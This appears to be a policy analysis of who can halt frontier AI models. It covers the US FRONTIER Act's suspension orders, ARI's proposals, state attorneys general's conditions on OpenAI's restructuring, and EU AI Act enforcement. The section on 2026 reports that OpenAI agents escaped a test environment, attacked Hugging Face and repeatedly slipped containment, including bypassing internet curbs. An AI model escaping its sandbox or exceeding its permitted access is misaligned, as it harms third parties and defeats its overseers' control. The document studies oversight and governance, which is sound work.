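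A verifier that believed the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could act on the referral or ignore it. Referrals might also start late, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. If no suitable organisation got a licence, the duty would never begin.

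The bill sets a lower bar for an emergency order than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on roughly the scale in the state laws. Under that wording, a present risk is enough even if the disaster is not close. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and lawyers for the developer in the example would argue that a leaky filter is not an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wants officials to have tools for closing safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

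Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too close. The order itself would come in two stages. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, and it takes effect at once. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to rule.

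The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

Delay benefits the developer at every stage. If the developer requests a hearing and the Secretary never rules, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order expires after 45 days. A second provisional order would need materially different facts.

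Before a final order, the developer can go to court only on constitutional grounds. Afterwards, it can challenge the suspension in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The model stays suspended during the case unless the judge lifts the order. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

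An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the model's files could keep using them.

The Secretary must publish redacted versions of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but need not publish provisional orders. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, so legislators would know about a six-week suspension that the public might never hear of. No clause requires the Secretary to announce a decision to ignore a verifier's referral. Developers must publish redacted copies of the regular verification reports, but not of the supplemental ones.

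Lori Trahan's office says these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the president would have to use this procedure, and a developer could sue over any attempt to go around it. That could restrain the informal pressure ARI describes, if the developer was willing to take the administration to court.

### ARI's halt while a dispute lasts

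ARI would reverse the default in cases like the example. Each developer would have to state in its safety framework when it would stop work on a model or hold back a release. The developer should halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, so the disagreement about the virus filter could delay the launch even without an emergency.

ARI does not specify whose objection would count or set a deadline for resolving it. If any examiner could start a dispute that nobody had to resolve, the most pessimistic examiner would have the kind of lone veto that Bostrom and colleagues warned about. If only the regulator's own doubts counted, the outside tester in the example would have to persuade the regulator first.

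Government examiners would test models and inspect companies continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. They would also judge whether each developer's framework met federal minimum standards. Private verifiers could later check whether developers followed their frameworks, if a healthy market for such work emerged, but only the government could impose a penalty or a halt. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

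ARI also disagrees with the FRONTIER Act about whether people should be able to sue verifiers. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. ARI accepts that limited protection may help start a market that barely exists, but would remove that protection once the public depended mainly on private checks. A verifier that couldn't be sued for carelessness would have less reason to risk displeasing the developer paying it, though it could still lose its licence.

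ARI would let named senior officials halt a model's development or release, or recall the model from service, over dangers that the standards had missed. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An independent judge would be involved within days, whereas the FRONTIER Act could keep a developer waiting up to 45 days. The government would also have to assemble its evidence very quickly.

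The table compares the three designs.

| | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the model | Only the developer | The Commerce Secretary, or possibly a court enforcing the developer's own framework | The federal regulator, or named senior officials in an emergency |
| What happens if nobody decides | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | A halt over a disputed safeguard continues, but an emergency order lapses |
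| Court review | None described | Final orders, and earlier only for constitutional claims | A court must approve any lasting emergency order |
| What the public can read | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Final orders and regular verification reports, both with redactions | Safety frameworks, test results at release and regular risk reports |
| Role of states and cities | None in the evaluation | State attorneys general can receive reports and sue, but cities have no formal role | None in the federal process, though states may pass stricter laws |

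### No formal seat for states or cities

None of the three designs gives states a formal role in deciding whether to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, since state attorneys general who opt in would receive the verifiers' reports, including the supplemental ones, and could ask the Commerce Department to review redactions in the published versions. But no clause lets them demand an emergency order, join the hearing, or appeal if the Secretary does nothing.

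States would have one indirect way to halt a release. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, and a state attorney general who had opted in could ask a court for an injunction to enforce that duty. For example, if a developer's framework ruled out releasing a model with an inadequate virus filter, a state could try to stop the launch by seeking an injunction. This option would be new even for California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier laws do not provide for a court order against a release.

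The federal government could take control of such a case, however. The state would normally have to notify the US attorney general before suing, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's lawsuit. An administration that wanted the model released could file its own suit and pursue it slowly.

Cities would have even less power. Their officials could report safety incidents through a confidential channel open to any member of the public. The Commerce Department would have to review reports from developers but not those from the public.

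Under ARI's framework, a state would have no part in the federal decision, but it could in principle pass a law requiring its own approval before a release, which would be a true consent right. Both the FRONTIER Act as introduced and OpenAI's blueprint would preempt such a law.

### Should one federal official decide?

OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and experts in biological and nuclear defence that no private company can match. States also have little of this. To judge whether the advice in the example would help someone make a virus, an official may need information that biodefence agencies keep secret.

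The FRONTIER Act makes this advantage harder to use because the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order at a hearing, and the clause contains no exception for classified material. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because state officials and independent scientists cannot challenge evidence they are not allowed to see.

A single official can also act faster than a group of governments. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, whereas fifty states might spend weeks agreeing on one. This is a good reason for one person to sign the order, but not a reason to bar a state from requesting one.

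Supporters of a federal decision also stress that the whole country uses the same models. In a press release, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "a single, clear national standard". If Ohio suspended a model that Indiana allowed, people in Ohio could get round the suspension fairly easily. A national decision avoids this problem, but a mistaken one exposes every state at once.

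A serious objection to giving the Commerce Secretary this power is that the president can dismiss the secretary, which leaves the decision open to political pressure. The administration's handling of chip exports shows what that pressure might look like. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated one of Nvidia's major customers for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

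A president could press the Secretary to suspend a critic's model or to leave an ally's alone. The FRONTIER Act protects better against suspensions made under such pressure, since the Secretary must give written reasons, inform Congress and eventually defend the order in court. It offers little protection against a refusal to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The bill would not change that presumption, because it never requires the Secretary to issue an order or even to answer a referral.

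According to MeriTalk, ARI's president, Brad Carson, has called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress has stalled. A state backstop would matter most when the Secretary is wrong. Suppose the Secretary and one state could each block a release, and each independently misjudged 16% of models, the error rate in the earlier example of five governments. Both would miss a dangerous model only 2.6% of the time, but at least one would wrongly block a safe model 29% of the time. Both effects would shrink if the state relied on the same test results as the Secretary.

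Letting a state start the process without giving it a veto would avoid much of that harm. For example, Congress could allow any state attorney general who had opted in to petition for an emergency order. The Secretary could refuse, but would have to publish an answer within ten days and give reasons. A mistaken petition would take up some of the developer's time and cost it legal fees, but would not block the launch.

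## How two state attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

None of the federal designs would give a state a formal say in halting a model, but Delaware and California already have some influence over how OpenAI makes decisions. In October 2025 their attorneys general set conditions on the company's restructuring. They relied on charity law, which applied because OpenAI had started as a charity.

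### Why Delaware and California had a say

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit and ran it from San Francisco. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to sell products such as ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's board controlled that subsidiary. A charity has no owners to sue its directors if they misuse its assets, so the law gives that job to a public official. In Delaware, that official is the attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so its beneficiaries were "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

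California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities under a state statute that also covers out-of-state nonprofits doing business or holding assets there. Opponents of the restructuring and OpenAI's lawyers disagreed about how the two states' laws fitted together. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to the "purported inapplicability" of that doctrine. Five months later, OpenAI signed a memorandum that describes the nonprofit as covered by the California statute.

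Each attorney general formally held something closer to a veto than a consent right. Either could have asked a court to stop the deal, but OpenAI could presumably have gone ahead if both had stayed silent. In practice, OpenAI wanted their clearance before going ahead. Fortune (2025) called Delaware's decision a critical regulatory hurdle, and a long delay by either office could have cost OpenAI money.

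### From the first plan to the October deal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. That December, OpenAI said it would explore turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own part of the new company but no longer control it. More than 50 California organisations asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). OpenAI also had a deadline, because SoftBank, which had led a $40 billion funding round, could reduce its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

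On 5 May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, credited civic leaders and discussions with both attorneys general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI says its nonprofit will remain in control of its for-profit business* (2025). Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed". Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, objected that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the charitable mission first.

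The two offices then negotiated for almost six more months. Bonta's office signed its memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings announced her statement of no objection the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, and Microsoft received 27%.

### The conditions

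The Foundation held 26% of the company, too little to control it through ordinary shares. Under the memorandum (California Department of Justice, 2025), it also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. It keeps these powers only while it holds the special shares, which its board may give up. Most of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board. Only two had to serve on the Foundation's board alone, and the Foundation had a year from the deal to meet that requirement.

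On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This partly answers Not For Private Gain's objection by putting the mission first again for one kind of decision. However, the memorandum doesn't define a safety issue. Suppose testers want six more weeks with a model and a competitor is about to launch. The directors could take the lost sales into account if they called the delay a scheduling question rather than a safety issue.

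The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has the most direct power over releases. A contract with the company must give it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, which amounts to a consent right inside the corporation. It can also require precautions, including halting a release, even if the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds. The state frontier laws have no equivalent, since they only hold a developer to the framework it wrote.

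This power predates the attorneys general's conditions. The Foundation's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the deal preserved it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can observe all its board meetings and receives the safety information the company's directors get. The board could still narrow the committee's authority, but had to tell Bonta's office in advance of any material change. The memorandum sets the committee no deadline and does not specify whether a release goes ahead if the committee never decides. The contract may cover this, but OpenAI only had to give the contract to the attorney general, not publish it.

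California also gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a new mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Delaware gets advance notice of significant governance changes, but neither state gets notice of a model release.

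### What a court could enforce

The memorandum is enforceable. Neither party can end it alone, and the San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes. If OpenAI moved the safety committee into the company or skipped a required notice, Bonta could cite the specific term it had broken. The notice clause does not let him forbid a change, but the 21 days give him time to ask a judge to block it under charity law.

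Other terms would be much harder to enforce. OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but the memorandum contains no standard for judging those measures. The company's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to the directors' other duties. The memorandum also sets no fine for a breach.

Bonta's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If it withheld something important, he could argue that his agreement no longer holds. But by then the company would have issued shares and taken investors' money, and a judge might hesitate to unwind the deal. Delaware's announcement calls OpenAI's commitments a condition of the statement of no objection but does not describe a procedure for enforcing them.

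### What the two offices did in 2026

The first public call to use the agreement concerned money and independence more than model safety. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the deal after evidence emerged in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a check on whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments.

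In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Delaware served its own subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

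On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court, the same court that the memorandum names for disputes. But the suit rests on other grounds, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety. Neither the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions the memorandum or charity law. No public record has emerged of either attorney general invoking the 2025 conditions over the attack.

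The conditions fit the attack poorly because the halt power concerns releases, and the agents did their damage during testing. The committee's wider authority covers model development, so it could have demanded a more secure test environment, but an attorney general has no power to order the committee to act. To sue under the memorandum, Bonta would probably have to show that OpenAI had denied the committee its promised authority. Arguing that the public was misled or endangered is easier.

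The unfair competition claim carries a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction could matter more than the money because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

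The suit also casts doubt on the memorandum's promise of regular meetings and "timely information". According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed reports. But if Bonta's account is right, quarterly access to senior staff did not get him the facts he needed about the most serious incident since the deal.

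OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No state ordered either step. The memorandum does not require the safety committee to announce when it halts a release, or to explain why it let one proceed. The company must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so voters who rely on that report could wait up to a year to learn who stopped a model.

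### Critics and defenders

Jennings said the commitments would let OpenAI keep innovating while "reinforcing guardrails" that guide the technology to humanity's benefit.

 

*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving OpenAI flexible enough to compete. The strongest evidence for the deal's defenders is that OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether, and the two attorneys general helped to stop that without a new statute or a trial.

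In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did fire Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later and several of the directors who had opposed him left. That episode supports Weissman's larger point, since a legal power to fire people gives the nonprofit little control if investors and staff can reverse a firing within a week.

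Musk's lawyer dismissed the agreement as "hastily arranged" (Bloomberg, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). This is among the weaker criticisms, because Delaware's review had lasted more than a year and Musk owns a competitor.

### How far the case works as a model

The attorneys general could make demands about safety only because safety was part of OpenAI's charitable mission. Charity law protects a nonprofit's purpose and assets, whatever they are. If the founders had set up a charity to publish computer science research, the same officials would have had little basis for protecting a committee that can halt releases.

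The attorneys general also had the most bargaining power before the deal closed, when OpenAI needed clearance and had a funding deadline. Since then, the memorandum has guaranteed California advance notice of only a few kinds of change. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026. A listing would not by itself trigger the 21-day notice if it left control, the mission and the Foundation's special rights intact.

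The two attorneys general negotiated on behalf of all humanity, but only voters in their own states elected them, and those states had their own interests. The memorandum's opening pages discuss jobs and tax revenue at length, and Altman assured Bonta shortly before the deal that OpenAI would stay and expand in California, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. ChatGPT users in Kenya or Ohio gained whatever protection the deal provides but could not vote for or against either official. Still, Bonta later sued one of the most valuable companies in his state, which suggests that its economic importance did not deter him from challenging it.

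Outsiders could send petitions, but the bargaining was private. OpenAI's 13-page letter of May 2025 became public because a journalist obtained it. California then published the signed terms, so people can check the result but cannot see what each side conceded.

Attorneys general have much less of this leverage over other frontier developers. Anthropic and xAI were set up as public benefit corporations, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies. No charity controls any of the four, so an attorney general could not use charity law to set terms for a restructuring in the same way.

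State consumer protection law applies to all of these companies. In 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI and wrote to Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI about harmful chatbot conversations. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states, not including California or Delaware, demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until the company could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states would need a court to enforce that demand. Consumer law also usually applies after a company has misled or harmed someone, whereas the charity review let two states bargain over OpenAI's governance in advance. That review gives founders a reason not to start their next AI company as a charity.

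## How the European Union divides power over AI with its member states

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gained a say over OpenAI through privacy law, as Delaware and California did through charity law. In 2023 its order led OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT across Italy. The European Union had no AI law at the time, but it had the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in all 27 member states and leaves enforcement to national authorities. Article 58(2)(f) allows them to limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, and a chatbot cannot run if it may not process what its users type.

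### Italy restricts ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Garante's president issued the provisional order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, using an emergency power to act without his colleagues. They ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts the order's grounds, which included false information about people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13.

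The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met a set of conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI made its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and added a form for EU citizens who did not want the company to train on their data (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). Because this form was open to people across the EU, the Italian order also benefited users in other member states, such as France and Poland. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks.

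The Garante was less successful when it fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024 and ordered the company to run a public awareness campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

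Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads cases that cross borders. OpenAI had no EU base when Italy's Garante restricted ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. OpenAI later set one up in Ireland, and the Irish authority became its lead supervisor (*OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*). The Garante would now normally have to leave such a case to the Irish authority. The GDPR lets other authorities impose urgent measures in their own countries, but only in exceptional circumstances and for at most three months.

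DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was harder to regulate. In January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to *IA* (2025), a Garante press release. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and restricted the service (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls the restriction "definitive", although the authority also opened an investigation and reserved the right to decide again when it ended.

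The effect of such an order on users depends heavily on the company. OpenAI, which wanted to return to Italy, blocked its own service there, but a company that denies the law applies to it may keep its website running. The order also cannot stop Italians from downloading DeepSeek's published model files and running them without sending the company any data.

### How one country's restriction can spread

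The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much like other products that can hurt people. It distinguishes a system, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, from the general-purpose model it may be built on. National "market surveillance authorities" supervise most systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the amendments in force since 27 July 2026.

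The AI Act works much like ceiling preemption on the matters it covers. A member state cannot restrict an AI system on grounds that the Act does not allow, although it may give workers stronger protection and keeps its powers over national security. The EU also requires every member state to set up authorities to enforce the rules. Congress could not require this of American states under the Supreme Court's decision in *Printz*.

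A national restriction on an AI system starts under Article 79. An authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority gives the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, the authority must take provisional measures, such as a ban in its own country, and notify the Commission and the other member states.

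The other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on harmful manipulation. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must promptly take appropriate measures of their own. One country's ban can therefore spread across the EU without the other 26 governments actively approving it. Under the American federal proposals, a release can in most cases go ahead if nobody objects.

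If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the measure is justified. It consults the company and the country concerned, and must rule within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must act against the system. If not, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it.

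An objection is therefore a request for a Commission ruling, which is much weaker than a veto. If any of the 26 other governments could veto a restriction, few restrictions might survive, even if each government objected only rarely. The procedure also avoids Scharpf's joint-decision trap, because the member states never have to agree among themselves. A government that dislikes the Commission's ruling can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice.

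The Act sets no consequence if the Commission misses its deadline. The national ban would presumably stay in force in the country that imposed it, since only a ruling obliges that country to withdraw it, but it would not extend to other member states. Neither article requires anyone to publish the restriction or the reasons for it, so users might lose access to a chatbot without learning why.

National authorities also have fewer grounds for starting the procedure now than they will later. The amendments postponed the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, an authority must rely mainly on the prohibitions and on transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Once the high-risk rules apply,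 Article 82 will let an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

### The Commission's power over models

No member state can use Article 79 against a general-purpose model. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules on models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches that level, but does not need permission to release it.

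The following articles give the AI Office a series of increasingly strong tools:

- Article 89 lets it monitor developers, and lets companies that build on a model complain about the model's developer.
- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk.
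- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 in effect lets the Commission veto a model after its release. A developer that ignores a veto risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is at least 15 times the $1 million that California can seek for a violation.

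Outside experts can prompt an investigation. The Commission selects a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI companies, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. After informing the member states' representatives, the Commission may use its powers, but like the US Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, it is not required to act.

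Under Article 88, a national authority can ask the Commission to act on a model where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work, but the article sets no deadline for an answer. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks details about the underlying model, it can apply to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office must then, within 30 days, supply whatever information it considers relevant.

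### What the 2026 amendments moved to Brussels

Until this year, a member state had a better claim to act against a frontier developer's own chatbot. Article 75 of the *EU AI Act* as first adopted gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but did not describe those powers as exclusive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems. Its authority also covers systems whose model was developed by another company in the same group, and AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU already supervises centrally.

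The new rule covers ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the models it runs on. National authorities still oversee some systems of this kind, including those in regulated products such as medical devices and those for critical infrastructure or the courts. They also oversee most deployers. If a hospital in Lyon misuses ChatGPT, French officials can act against the hospital but must leave OpenAI to the AI Office.

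A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office must give the request the "utmost account" and reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before restricting a system in that country's market, but it doesn't need the authority's agreement.

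Companies under the AI Office's supervision will also report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the Office, which must pass the relevant details to the country where the company or its legal representative is located. If an incident happens in Greece and the company's representative is in Ireland, the Act guarantees that Irish authorities receive the details, but not that Greek authorities do.

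Along with the new cases, the AI Office gained the power to inspect business premises, seal records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check that it isn't arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is needed. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. The AI Office must publish its findings of non-compliance and any commitments it makes binding, except for confidential material. Articles 79 and 81 require less disclosure for a national ban.

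EU lawmakers agreed to these changes quickly. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and the AI Office's exclusive authority applied from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began the same day. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had adopted rules for its proceedings in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These powers are too new to judge by results, since even a request that a national authority sent on the first day could have waited until 2 December for a reply.

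### A chatbot banned in Austria

Suppose a Portuguese company sells a companion chatbot that runs on an American developer's model. Austria's authority finds that the chatbot manipulates lonely users into ruinous spending, a practice the Act prohibits. On 1 March 2027 it gives the company 15 working days to fix the problem. The company disputes the finding and changes nothing, so on 23 March the authority bans the chatbot in Austria and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

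If nobody objects by 22 April, the ban counts as justified, and the other 26 countries must take measures too. If Portugal's authority objects in time, perhaps because it trusts the company's account or wants to protect a local employer, the Commission has until 22 May to decide. Meanwhile, the chatbot stays banned in Austria but can remain on sale in Portugal.

None of this affects the model, which Austrians can still use through dozens of other products, some of which may manipulate people in the same way. If the Austrian authority suspects that the model itself is at fault, it can ask the Commission to investigate. It probably can't use the 30-day procedure to obtain information about the model, because the procedure covers only high-risk systems and a companion chatbot is unlikely to be one. Without that information, it would have to test the chatbot from the outside.

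If the American developer had itself sold the chatbot, Austria could not have imposed the ban under the AI Act. A request on 1 March would have entitled Austria to a reply by 1 July. The table shows how much an authority's powers depend on what it wants to restrict.

| What Austria wants to restrict | Who decides | What Austria can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot built on another company's model | Austria first, then the Commission if it or another country objects | Ban the chatbot provisionally in Austria |
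| A chatbot from the model's own developer | The Commission's AI Office, with some exceptions | Send a request and get a reply within four months |
| The underlying model | The Commission, through the AI Office | Send a request, with no deadline for a reply |
| A chatbot's use of personal data, under the GDPR | The authority in the company's EU home country, or any national authority if it has no EU base | Impose urgent limits for up to three months |

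The AI Act leaves the GDPR's powers intact, so the power in the last row remains. That power would help Austria only if the complaint concerned personal data, and a chatbot can manipulate people while handling their data lawfully.

### The AI Board advises

Member states are represented on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Each government appoints one representative for three years, renewable once, so Malta has as many seats as Germany. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure, including its voting rules for all other matters, by a two-thirds majority (18 of 27). One representative chairs the Board, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer.

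The AI Office attends meetings of the European AI Board but has no vote. It also provides the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda, and preparing the agenda can give it more influence than a vote alongside the 27 member states would.

The Board can issue opinions on its own initiative, including on the scientific panel's alerts, and member states can send it their views on those alerts. The Board cannot order an investigation, stop one or overrule the Commission. Even if all 27 governments said through the Board that a model should leave the market, the Commission would still decide. Governments that wanted a stronger role would have to change the Act, which requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament.

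### Late authorities, and Germany's version of the problem

The system relies on national authorities that many companies could not find on time. Member states had to publish contact details for these authorities by 2 August 2025. Almost a year later, the amending regulation still gave "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, without naming the countries that were late. A country without a working authority cannot start the Article 79 procedure. It also cannot object to another country's ban, which makes it easier for the ban to spread.

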